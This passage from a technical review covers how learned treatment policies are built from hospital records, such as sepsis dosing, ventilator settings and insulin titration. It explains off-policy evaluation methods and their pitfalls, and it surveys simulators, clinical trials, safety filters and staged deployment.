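and accepts a match of at least 0.95. This formula compares the pattern of the measurements and ignores their overall size. If each measurement is a distance from the average, a patient whose values are all three times as far from average as another's has a similarity of exactly 1. The program could therefore attach a mildly ill patient's recovery to the early course of somebody much sicker. Because it deliberately joins bad beginnings to good endings, such mistakes would tend to make recovery look too easy.

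The published formula also keeps the first patient's treatment at the join but takes the next state from the second patient, who may have received a different treatment. If the first patient received no vasopressor and the second received a high dose, the new stay shows blood pressure rising without the drug. Shin and colleagues prove that stitched steps stay close to recorded ones, but their proof assumes that similar patients respond similarly to the same treatment, which does not cover a join between two different treatments.

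They also tested the method on MIMIC-III sepsis records, where stitching brought the recommended doses closer to the clinicians'. They had no ground truth to check against, so the other scores were estimates from old records. One of these estimates fell from 13.27 to 10.86 with one reward and rose from −4.70 to −3.33 with another, so it is hard to tell whether patients would benefit. Stitching adds no patients or new responses to treatment, and it assumes that two people who match on the recorded variables are interchangeable, which is wrong when there is a hidden factor.

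### Bringing in evidence from outside the records

Physiological knowledge adds information because it comes from experiments and from patients outside the database, so equations such as those for insulin and glucose can correct a simulator that learned from badly timed records. Liu and colleagues describe a system for kidney injury that combines a learned simulator with penalties for breaking clinical rules.

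Limits set by experts also add information, but it is narrower. A maximum dose rules out absurd recommendations without showing which of the remaining doses is best. Experts can also set limits only on what the program can observe. In the artificial sepsis example, the data omit glucose. Stopping treatment when heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are all normal looks reasonable, and a rule based on those three signs would probably permit it. An expert could help more by asking why glucose was missing.

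Records from more hospitals add information when doctors there treat similar patients differently. Suppose a second hospital also has 100 severe and 100 mild patients and uses the same drug, but its doctors give it to half of each group. Survival there is 77.5% with the drug and 65% without it, and this 12.5-point difference is the drug's true effect. If researchers pool the two hospitals, survival is 72.3% with the drug and 72.5% without it, so the drug appears to do nothing. Comparing the hospitals separately would at least show that their results conflict. To know which result to trust, researchers would need to find out how doctors at each hospital chose which patients got the drug.

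A randomised trial removes this difficulty because chance decides who receives the drug. With about 200 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 77.5% and 65% survival. Ordinary records from the first hospital could not do this, however many there were, if they omitted severity. The steroid study therefore describes its policy as a source of hypotheses and calls for prospective trials. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which builds a simulator of sepsis patients, lists prospective testing of the simulator's predictions among the main open problems.

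Trials can fill only some of the gaps in the records. Researchers can compare two doses when doctors disagree about which is better, but they cannot leave deteriorating patients untreated to find out how quickly they die. Because doctors treat these patients, the records don't show what happens without treatment either, so a simulator will have to rely on physiology and the doctors' judgement.

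## Judging a policy before any patient receives it

Before testing a new policy in a trial, a hospital would want some evidence that it is likely to help. That evidence has to come from the records of past patients, whose doctors followed their own judgement and often chose different treatments than the policy would. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates from these records how the new policy would perform. Researchers can reweight past patients, estimate the value of each treatment, combine those two approaches, or run the policy in a simulator.

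### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* relies on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose, and 15 survived (75%). They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 56 survived (70%). The new policy would give the high dose 60% of the time, so high-dose patients are three times too rare in the records and low-dose patients are twice too common. Counting each high-dose patient three times and each low-dose patient half a time gives an estimated survival rate of

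(15 × 3 + 56 × 0.5) / 100 = 73%.

Over a whole stay, a patient's weight is the product of these ratios for every decision,

w = Π π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t),

and the estimate of the policy's value is the average of w × R, where R is the patient's return. This estimate is correct on average if three things hold. Clinicians must sometimes have chosen every treatment that the policy might choose, in every state where it might choose it. The researchers must know the clinicians' probabilities π_b. And there must be no hidden factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

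The second condition is hard to meet because researchers have to estimate π_b from the same records. If they underestimate each probability by 10% over 13 decisions, the weight is about 3.9 times its correct value.

Long stays also produce extreme weights. If a policy always gives a dose that clinicians chose 10% of the time, a patient who received that dose four steps in a row has a weight of 10,000. In a test group of 3,855 patients, one such survivor with a return of 100 adds 259 to the average, although no policy can score above 100. When Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted importance sampling on sepsis records, the estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

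*Weighted importance sampling* divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns, but the estimate is biased when few patients have substantial weight. If only one patient's treatment matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's return.

Some researchers also clip, or cap, very large weights. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because it gives less weight to the patients whose treatment was most typical of the new policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis policy in which a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several doses and another program picks one by its predicted long-term value. Fewer weights had to be clipped for this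 policy than for one that picked the highest-valued of all 25 doses. Staying close to what clinicians did therefore makes a policy easier to evaluate, though not necessarily better.

### Effective sample size

Reweighted patients carry less information than the same number of ordinary ones, since a few of them dominate the average. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

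ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the 100 patients give an effective sample size of 50. If the policy always gave the high dose, only the 20 high-dose patients would count, each with a weight of 5, and the effective sample size would be 20. This reduction in effective sample size compounds with each treatment decision during a stay.

Many learned policies are fixed, meaning they always give the same treatment in a given state. A patient's weight in the evaluation then drops to zero the first time the doctor chose a different treatment. Suppose a fixed policy has a 50% chance of matching the clinician at each of 18 steps. The chance of matching at every step is about one in 262,000, so we would expect about 0.06 matches among 17,000 patients. With a 90% chance at each step, we would expect about 2,550.

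Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches for a learned sepsis policy and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. With a survival rate of about 80%, the estimated survival rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points even if those 25 patients were weighted equally. The weights are rarely equal. If one patient had a weight of 50 and the other 24 had a weight of 1, the formula would give an effective sample size of about two.

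The patients who matched also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the doctor fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues then tried a policy that always gives the doctors' most common treatment, which is as close to the doctors' choices as a fixed policy can get. It matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

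One suggestion is to evaluate policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments, which gives more patients in the historical data a weight above zero in the estimate. A doctor could then choose among the suggested treatments. But the estimate applies only to the spread-out policy, so it does not show how well patients would do if doctors always took the top suggestion.

Another solution is to choose a problem with fewer decisions. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied loop diuretics, drugs that make the body pass more salt and water. Their policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for at most eight days, and leaves the decision to the clinician when the choice seems to have little effect on the outcome. Such a policy can match the recorded treatment of far more patients than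 one that chooses among 25 doses every four hours.

### Estimating the value of each treatment

*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not need patients who matched the policy throughout. It fits a function Q(s, a) to single transitions by repeatedly moving its values towards

r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the treatments available in the next state. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state at this point, while fitted Q-evaluation uses the average over what the policy would choose. The policy's estimated value is then the average of Q over patients' first states and the policy's first choices.

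Suppose the policy's first treatment left 70% of recorded patients stable and 30% in shock. Of the stable patients who then received the policy's next treatment, 90% survived, and of those in shock, 50% did. The estimated survival rate is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%,

even if no single patient received both of the policy's treatments.

The records still have to cover each step of the policy, in the states that the policy leads to. If no patient in shock had received the recommended treatment, the fitted function would still return an estimate. If that estimate were 50% and the true value were 20%, the real survival rate under the policy would be 69%. The method also assumes that the state contains everything relevant from the patient's history and that the chosen type of function can represent the true values.

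*Doubly robust estimation* starts from such predictions and corrects them using reweighted patients. For a single decision, the formula is

(1/N) Σ [Σ π(a|sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))],

where the inner sum runs over the treatments and aᵢ is the treatment that patient i received. For a whole stay, researchers apply the same correction at every step.

In the dosing example, suppose the model predicts 90% survival on the high dose, when the recorded rate is 75%, and correctly predicts 70% on the low dose. Its prediction for the new policy is 82%. Survival among the 20 high-dose patients was 15 percentage points lower than predicted, and each has a weight of 3, so the correction is −9 points and the final estimate is 73%.

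The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices are right. But the correction can only use patients who received the treatment being evaluated. If nobody had received the high dose, the estimate would have stayed at 82%. Confounding makes both the predictions and the probabilities wrong, so this method does not remove it.

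Pei and colleagues report that their sepsis policy scored 0.214 higher than clinicians on a doubly robust estimate (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300) and also scored higher under fitted Q-evaluation. This agreement makes a chance error in either calculation less likely, but it is weaker evidence that the policy is better, because both methods used the same patients and the same recorded variables.

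Researchers can also run the policy in a patient simulator, starting from recorded first states, and average the returns. The historical data must have enough coverage for the simulator to be accurate at every step the policy takes. Simulation takes little compute, so the results can look very precise. With 100,000 simulated stays, the standard error of an 80% survival rate is about 0.1 percentage points, but that figure doesn't include any error in the simulator itself.

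### Scoring a policy in the simulator that trained it

A simulated score is least trustworthy when the policy learned in the same simulator. Suppose 25 doses all lead to 80% survival, and the records contain 20 patients on each. By chance, the best-looking dose will show about 95% survival on average. A simulator that uses the survival rates in these records predicts 95% for that dose, so the learner chooses it. Testing the policy in the same simulator gives 95% again, although the true rate is 80%.

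A second simulator built by counting the same 500 patients would give the same estimate. If researchers instead gave the dose to 20 new patients, the average result would be 80%. The same problem may affect Yan and colleagues' 78% fall in estimated mortality, because their training and scoring simulators were of the same type and came from the same database.

In a 2026 review of simulators and offline learning for heart pumps, Li and colleagues conclude that a test inside the simulator used to optimise a policy cannot independently confirm that the policy works. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) recounts their argument.

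Testing a policy on patients not used in training removes the chance part of this error. Researchers also have to choose one policy before the test, because picking the best of many by test score brings the problem back. Lee and colleagues compared settings on ten random splits of hospital stays from 2015 to 2018, trained a final policy on all of those stays, and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

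Testing on a later year also shows whether the results hold when clinical practice changes. But the study's 36,570 stays came from only 23,945 patients, so a split by year may put different stays of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

Lee and colleagues also checked their method by estimating mortality under the clinicians' own policy, and the estimate matched the actual 2019 rate of 6.2%. A method must pass this check to be useful, but passing is easy because the weights stay close to 1 when a policy copies what the clinicians did.

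**A separately built simulator.** A second simulator is useful if its errors are likely to differ from those of the first, for example because it uses records from another hospital or equations based on physiology. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twin Verification* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns a ventilator policy from records and then checks it in a digital twin. How much such a check adds depends on the source of the twin's predictions, because two simulators that learned from the same records will usually share the same confounding.

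**Simple comparison policies.** An evaluation method that gives a good score to an obviously bad policy cannot support a claim about a learned one. Gottesman and colleagues compared a learned sepsis policy with the clinicians' policy, random doses, and never giving fluids or vasopressors, using 50 random splits of the data. The learned policy seemed to do better than the clinicians' policy on a weighted doubly robust estimate. That advantage disappeared on a weighted importance sampling estimate, which used no model, and never giving either treatment seemed to be the best policy of all.

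The only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those who received no treatment, and they were less ill than the treated patients from the start. In principle, the weights should correct for this by counting any untreated patient in deep shock many times. But doctors hardly ever leave such patients untreated, so the data contained almost no one to weight this way.

It is also useful to compare a learned policy with a program that copies the clinicians' most common choice. In Chang and Kuo's ventilator simulator, the best learned policy far outperformed choices sampled in the same proportions as the physicians' but only slightly outperformed such a program.

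An average over all patients can hide whether an apparent benefit comes from cases that the records cover well or poorly. Suppose a policy appears to raise survival by 5 percentage points overall, with an estimated gain of 1 point in the 80% of hospital stays that the records cover well and 21 points in the rest. The poorly covered stays, where predictions are least reliable, then account for 4.2 of the 5 points.

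Reporting where a policy differs from clinicians is also informative. Lee and colleagues sorted patients into 60 states. Their policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 states, recommended the clinicians' usual choice in 22 and recommended something different in only two. Among stays that included those two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points for the difference. This claim is much more modest than proposing a new way to treat everyone, and doctors can examine it by reviewing two kinds of patient. The interval does not account for confounding, so the true uncertainty is wider.

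### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's evaluation shows why these checks matter. With stays of about 13 steps, the policy's estimated value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality rate of about 2%, while the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to about 18%. For that estimate to be right, the policy would have to prevent almost nine in ten sepsis deaths, which is very hard to believe.

Gottesman and colleagues' paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician and does not name it. But the paper studies almost the same formulation, with 750 groups of patients, 25 doses and 4-hour steps, so its criticisms of the evaluation methods also apply to the AI Clinician. The figure of 25 matching patients is for a policy that Gottesman and colleagues trained themselves. The AI Clinician's number may have been different, but a fixed policy with the same 25 options faces the same difficulty.

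Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. The graph for their learned policy was U-shaped, with mortality lowest at zero difference, but random doses and no treatment also produced U-shaped graphs. For vasopressors, the three graphs were indistinguishable. The U shape therefore may not show that following the learned policy saves lives.

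This happened because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. For the policy of no treatment, the difference is just the dose the patient received, so the graph shows mortality rising with severity. The other policies gave similar graphs because most recorded doses were small. Every dose level except the highest was close to zero on the scale of the graph, so recommending any of those levels looked much like recommending no treatment.

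In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues published a separate critique that examined the treatments the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied that year with a longer account of how their system worked. The added detail is useful, but it cannot make up for a lack of matching patients in the records.

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, recommend using hospital records for smaller tasks, such as suggesting modest changes to current practice that would be worth investigating. They compare abandoning the records to telling a doctor never to learn from colleagues.

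Later studies have made similarly large claims. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings with an estimated return of 83.3, against 51.1 for physicians. VentAI recommended changing the settings more often than clinicians changed them. A policy that disagrees with clinicians at many steps will usually match few complete stays, so its estimated return should be reported with an effective sample size.

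### Testing the methods on artificial diseases

Researchers can settle such disputes with a simulated disease because, unlike the real past, they can rerun it with a different policy. They have a simulated doctor generate records, give the learner only those records, and then run the finished policy on simulated patients to find its true score. Comparing that score with the estimate made from the records shows how well the evaluation method works.

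The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator lets researchers test insulin policies on virtual patients. Without such tests, Frost and colleagues could not have seen that binned records overstated their policies' returns. However, a diabetes program can receive a reward every time glucose is in range, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, while a sepsis program's reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the patient survived. An evaluation method that works for insulin may therefore do much worse for sepsis.

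EpiCare, which Mason Hargrave, Alex Spaeth and Logan Grosenick released in 2024, is closer to the hard case. It simulates courses of care that continue until the patient recovers or the episode ends. The learner sees only some of the patient's condition, and patients respond differently to the same treatment. The team tested five offline learning methods and five evaluation methods. The learning methods could improve on standard care when they had a great deal of data, but not with the small or moderate amounts typical in healthcare. Several evaluation methods that medical researchers commonly use performed poorly.

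The result about data agrees with Shin and colleagues' experiments on EpiCare, where policies trained on fewer stays scored far lower. The result about evaluation methods is more worrying because a hospital with too little data to train a good policy may also be unable to tell that its policy is bad.

DTR-Bench, from Zhiyao Luo and colleagues (2024), simulates chemotherapy, radiotherapy, and treatment for diabetes and sepsis. Learning programs did worse when the simulations included noise and differences between patients, and some failed to settle on a policy. These experiments test how well programs learn in simulation, so they provide less evidence about judging policies from old records.

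Both benchmarks advance in fixed time steps. In *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a policy can also choose how long to wait before its next decision. *MedGym* fits a separate simulator to each sepsis patient in its MIMIC-III data, combining a simplified physiological equation with a neural network that corrects it. The network predicts the patient's condition after any length of time, with random variation that grows with the wait.

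Wang and colleagues then grouped patients whose simulators predicted each other's data well. They trained policies for all patients, for one group or for one patient, and tested the first two kinds on simulators of patients left out of training. The reward depends on a version of the organ-failure score and penalizes vasopressor use. MedGym tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety, so dangerous lactate levels are visible even when a policy's overall score is good.

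The timing of decisions and the degree of personalisation substantially affected the results. They also mattered in a second test, on artificial records of patients with low blood pressure. The effect of timing supports Frost and colleagues' case for keeping real times in the data.

Wang and colleagues can run MedGym's rules, but those rules may not match how real patients respond to treatment. A single patient's stay includes few of the possible doses, so for most doses the simulator relies on its equation and on the network's extrapolation. It also learned from ordinary hospital records, including any confounding in them. MedGym is therefore useful for comparing learning methods under identical conditions, but a high score there does not show that real patients would benefit.

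### VentPilot and the limits of an association

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings by combining offline learning from patient records with the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and other centres presented it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. They used data from 3,002 adult patients to develop it, 283 from Seoul to test it and another 1,011 from Mayo Clinic to test it externally.

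The researchers compared patients by how closely their care resembled VentPilot's recommendations. They measured ventilator-free days, which usually means days alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period such as 28 days. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to the recommendations had 5.0 more of these days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, whose research group works on such methods, stresses that these figures are associations. Nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

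A difference of this size could arise even if the recommended settings had no benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 mildly ill patients average 22 ventilator-free days and 100 severely ill patients average 10, whatever settings they receive. Doctors use the recommended settings for 70 of the mildly ill patients and 30 of the severely ill ones. Patients given the recommended settings then average 18.4 days and the others 13.6, a difference of 4.8 days.

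The weighting in the VentPilot study should remove the part of this difference that comes from recorded severity. Matching similar patients is another way to remove it, and *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) presents an evaluation method based on matching. But neither weighting nor matching can adjust for something a doctor saw at the bedside that nobody recorded.

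The Mayo result still makes chance or a quirk of one hospital a less likely explanation, because it shows the same association in a second, larger group. It does much less to rule out hidden severity, because patients who are easier to ventilate probably receive more standard settings in both places. The VentPilot study also used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimated a higher value for its policy than for the clinicians' decisions. That estimate is on the study's reward scale and is separate from the difference in ventilator-free days.

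One way to judge such an association is to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain all of it. For a risk ratio R above 1, the *E-value* is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

If R is below 1, researchers use 1/R instead. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if its risk ratios with the treatment and with the outcome were both at least E.

The OVISS study, a 2025 analysis of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if doctors had followed its learned policy. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, gives 1.46 as its example of an E-value. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives the same E-value if its square root, 0.9, is used as an approximate risk ratio, a common conversion when deaths are frequent. A hidden factor linked this strongly to both the treatment and the risk of death could explain away the projected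 benefit, and a doctor's impression of how ill a patient is could easily be such a factor. The study included more than 14,000 patients, but including more would not have made the result less sensitive to a hidden factor.

The VentPilot results justify further testing, but they do not show that a patient would gain five days, or any days, if the hospital started using it. Its developers call for clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and effects.

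### What to look for in a paper

A paper that claims to have found a better treatment policy should include:

- The effective sample size, along with how ill the patients who count towards it were and how long they stayed.
- A test on patients whom the researchers did not use for training or for choosing among policies.
- The data and the type of model behind any simulator used for scoring.
- Scores from the same method for random treatment, no treatment and the clinicians' most common choice.
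- The estimated benefit in deaths or days in hospital, so that doctors can judge whether it is plausible.
- Separate results for well-covered and poorly covered decisions, and a description of the patients for whom the policy differs from clinicians.
- An estimate of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to cancel the benefit.

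## Moving from records to patient care

Most learned treatment policies never reach a patient. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three had tested a policy in a prospective human trial, which follows patients from the start of treatment. Two others used a simulated environment, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on old records. The three trials had 36 patients in total and involved insulin for diabetes, electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease and exercises for incontinence. None dealt with sepsis, although it has been one of the field's main subjects.

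### RL-DITR and the insulin trial

Of the three systems, only RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses, learned its policy inside a patient simulator. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the simulator from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, as described in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and before bed. The simulator is a transformer that predicts how a patient's glucose will change, given the patient's history and next insulin dose.

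The model's glucose predictions up to a day ahead were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on one set of test patients and 2.3 on another. This is a large error for insulin dosing, where the target range was 3.9 to 10.0. A patient with a predicted glucose of 5.5 could easily be at 3.4, which is too low.

To train the policy, Wang and colleagues minimised the sum of three terms,

L = L_recorded + L_simulated + L_clinician.

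The first term favours recorded doses that led to good glucose levels, and the second does the same for doses that the policy tried in the simulator. The third term grows with the difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's. It keeps the policy close to clinical practice without measuring coverage. But it requires a clinician's dose for comparison, so it cannot restrain the policy in states that occur only in the simulator.

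Wang and colleagues then tested the system in stages. They asked 15 doctors to choose 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients and compared the doses with those chosen by three specialists. RL-DITR's doses differed from the specialists' by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This is a sensible check for bad doses, but it measures agreement with specialists, so it cannot show that a policy improves on them. They also reported that patients had better glucose control when their doses were close to the recommended ones, but Gottesman and colleagues had found that this kind of comparison can make even random doses look good.

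Next, the hospital connected RL-DITR to its live records. Doctors reviewed 40 recommendations at the bedside and used the ones they approved. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret the rising adoption rate as a sign of growing trust, but doctors may also have become less critical.

The trial had 16 patients and no control group. For up to five days, a doctor reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and could reject any of them. The doctors accepted 90.2%. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Patients spent about 1% of the time below the range, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). These results are encouraging, but glucose would probably also have fallen under ordinary specialist care, with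 regular hospital meals and daily dose adjustments.

### A randomised comparison with senior doctors

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that provides the missing control group. The trial tested iNCDSS, which appears to be RL-DITR under another name. Both systems come from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, and several researchers worked on both.

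The trial had 149 patients in three hospitals. One group received doses that the program recommended and a doctor confirmed each morning. In the other group, endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the endocrinologists.

Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the program "noninferior" if the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, so the program met this standard, but the data did not show that it was better than the doctors. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

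The doctors accepted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations. The trial tested the program together with a supervising doctor, but the doctors changed so few recommendations that it is also good evidence about the program's own doses. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so the evidence doesn't cover them. Kidney disease, for example, slows the removal of insulin from the body, which makes overdosing easier.

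The order of the two trials was also less cautious than it looks. Screening for the larger, randomised trial began in October 2021, almost nine months before the 16-patient trial started, so researchers began it without results from the smaller trial.

Many of the other randomised trials of insulin programs test a different technology. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, covers both automated insulin delivery and advice to doctors, and warns against treating "AI-assisted" as a single category. A good result for an automated pump is therefore not evidence that a policy learned from hospital records is safe.

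### Brain stimulation and bladder training

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested policies on four people who already had electrodes in the brain. Approved devices deliver pulses at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. The policies adjusted the strength every two seconds, using the previous 20 seconds of brain activity. They could choose any strength from zero up to the patient's usual level, which clinicians had set.

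Gao and colleagues collected much of their own data. In early sessions, a program picked random strengths between the usual strength and a lower limit set for the patient's safety and comfort. After each monthly visit, the researchers added the new data to that patient's records and retrained the policies. They then used a model of the patient's responses to choose the most promising policies for the next visit.

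In about 15 hours of testing under clinical supervision, the learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy than fixed stimulation. Most comparisons of symptoms and patient ratings showed no significant difference, but four patients are too few to establish that the treatments work equally well. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, so the long-term effects are unknown.

The third trial tested an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed the app from the bladder diaries of 150 patients and then gave it to another 16 for three months (*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*). The median number of leaks a day fell from seven to four. Leakage typically lasts 3 to 12 months after surgery, so some of these men would have improved anyway, and without a control group the trial could not measure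 how many.

The app could recommend only small changes from a fixed list, such as 15 more minutes of pelvic-floor exercise, and it sent uncertain recommendations to a clinician for review. Fan and colleagues write that the app learned without real-time exploration in patients, but they also write that it occasionally tried an option other than the highest-scoring one. If it did this during the trial, it was exploring on patients, though the risk from a little extra exercise is low.

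### Introducing a policy in steps

A hospital could introduce a riskier treatment policy in four steps, each of which has to go well before the next begins.

| Step | Question it answers | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the program work on live data? | Its predictions are much worse than on old records, or it often recommends poorly covered doses |
| Advice to a clinician | Do clinicians notice and reject bad advice? | They accept doses that independent reviewers consider unsafe |
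| Supervised pilot | Does following the advice cause any obvious harm? | A patient suffers serious harm that the advice probably caused |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do at least as well as under usual care? | Early results show more deaths or serious complications |

In silent running, the program receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody treating the patient sees. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a database may list a lactate result at the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result arrived 40 minutes later. A program trained on those records is built to use a result that isn't available yet at the bedside. Silent running also lets researchers compare the simulator's predictions with what happens to new patients under their doctors' treatment. It cannot show whether the treatment the program recommended would have been better.

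**Advice to a clinician.** Doctors can protect patients from bad advice only if they recognise it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors and a mannequin in a simulation suite. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation that was either safe or deliberately unsafe, and could then change the prescription. The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones, so most of them evidently did not just copy bad advice. The fluid results are less reassuring, because the final doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations (155 millilitres an hour) as from the safe ones (171).

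The screen also showed four kinds of explanation for the recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that doctors looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, although the study was too small to rule this out. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings did not match how much they looked at them. A hospital should therefore test whether doctors catch errors instead of asking them whether the explanations help.

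A small supervised pilot can detect only common harms. None of the 16 patients in the RL-DITR pilot had severe hypoglycaemia, but even if the true risk were 17%, a group that size would have about a 5% chance of having no cases. Close supervision matters more than the final count of harms because it lets a doctor intervene before a mistake becomes serious.

Insulin is relatively easy to test in a randomised trial because glucose responds within hours and a sensor can measure it all day. In sepsis trials, researchers have to measure mortality, and they would need about 2,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 23% to 20%. This may partly explain why sepsis policies have not moved beyond retrospective evaluation.

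### Declining to advise

Even a policy that did well in a trial will sometimes be applied to a patient unlike any in its records. Before it shows a dose, the program can apply one of the coverage measures to the patient's current condition and the dose. If there are too few similar cases, it should give no recommendation, display the reason and leave the decision to the doctor. It should not show a standard dose instead, because a busy doctor could easily mistake that for a recommendation.

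Missing data can make this check fail. If nobody has measured a very sick patient's lactate and the program fills in the median, the patient may look average and be wrongly counted as well covered by the records. The program therefore also has to check which values were measured recently.

The hospital also needs to know how often the program declines at each level of severity. Declining more often for the sickest patients may be the right choice, but a good average result will then mostly reflect less severely ill patients.

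### Filtering unsafe doses

A safety filter checks each recommended dose against fixed rules and blocks or replaces any that break them. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined a filter with a policy they had already trained to follow four rules based on the 2021 sepsis guidelines. Without the filter, the policy's rate of rule violations was 22.88%. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions and reduced the rate to 0.41%. Zhang and Mi call this a 97.2% reduction, but their figures give 98.2%.

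This was a retrospective test in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, and no patient received the recommended treatment. The drop in violations is unsurprising because the filter and the test both use the guidelines as their standard. The drop does not show that more patients would survive. In the simulator, the trained policy achieved 78.4% survival, about the same as choosing doses at random.

A filter that intervenes this often creates a different policy. If each decision had an independent 21% chance of being changed, about 95% of stays with 13 decisions would include at least one changed dose. Researchers therefore have to evaluate the policy and the filter together, since hardly any patient would receive the full course of treatment chosen by the policy alone.

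The dose a filter substitutes can also be unsafe. Suppose a program recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.9 because a faulty sensor showed very low blood pressure, and the filter cuts it to the maximum of 0.5. The patient may need no vasopressor at all, so even 0.5 could be harmful. Withholding the recommendation and alerting the doctor is safer. The filter's rules also need regular review because treatment guidelines change, as the sepsis guidelines did again in 2026.

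### Randomising within limits

Filters and coverage checks keep a policy away from gaps in the records but do not fill them. Limited randomisation can fill some gaps, and phone apps are an easy place to try it because an unnecessary message does little harm.

HeartSteps, a walking app developed by Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues, could suggest some activity up to five times a day. In its first study, which lasted six weeks, the app chose at random each time whether to send a suggestion, except that it sent none while the user was driving. The data therefore contained many similar moments with and without a suggestion. For a later version, the researchers used these data to build simulated users so that they could test learning algorithms before giving one to real people.

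Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, started with less useful data. Its developers had electronic toothbrush recordings from an earlier study, but the people in that study had not received the app's messages. The developers could use the recordings to simulate brushing habits, but they had to make assumptions about how a message would change those habits. They tested their algorithms in several versions of the simulator so that their choice of algorithm would not depend on one set of assumptions.

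In the Oralytics trial, the program decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a message. It could make messages more or less likely as it learned, but the probability always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. A simple way to impose such limits is

p = min(0.8, max(0.2, p₀)),

where p₀ is the probability that the learning algorithm would otherwise use. Over 140 decisions, each person can then expect at least 28 messages and at least 28 occasions without one, however strongly the results favour one option.

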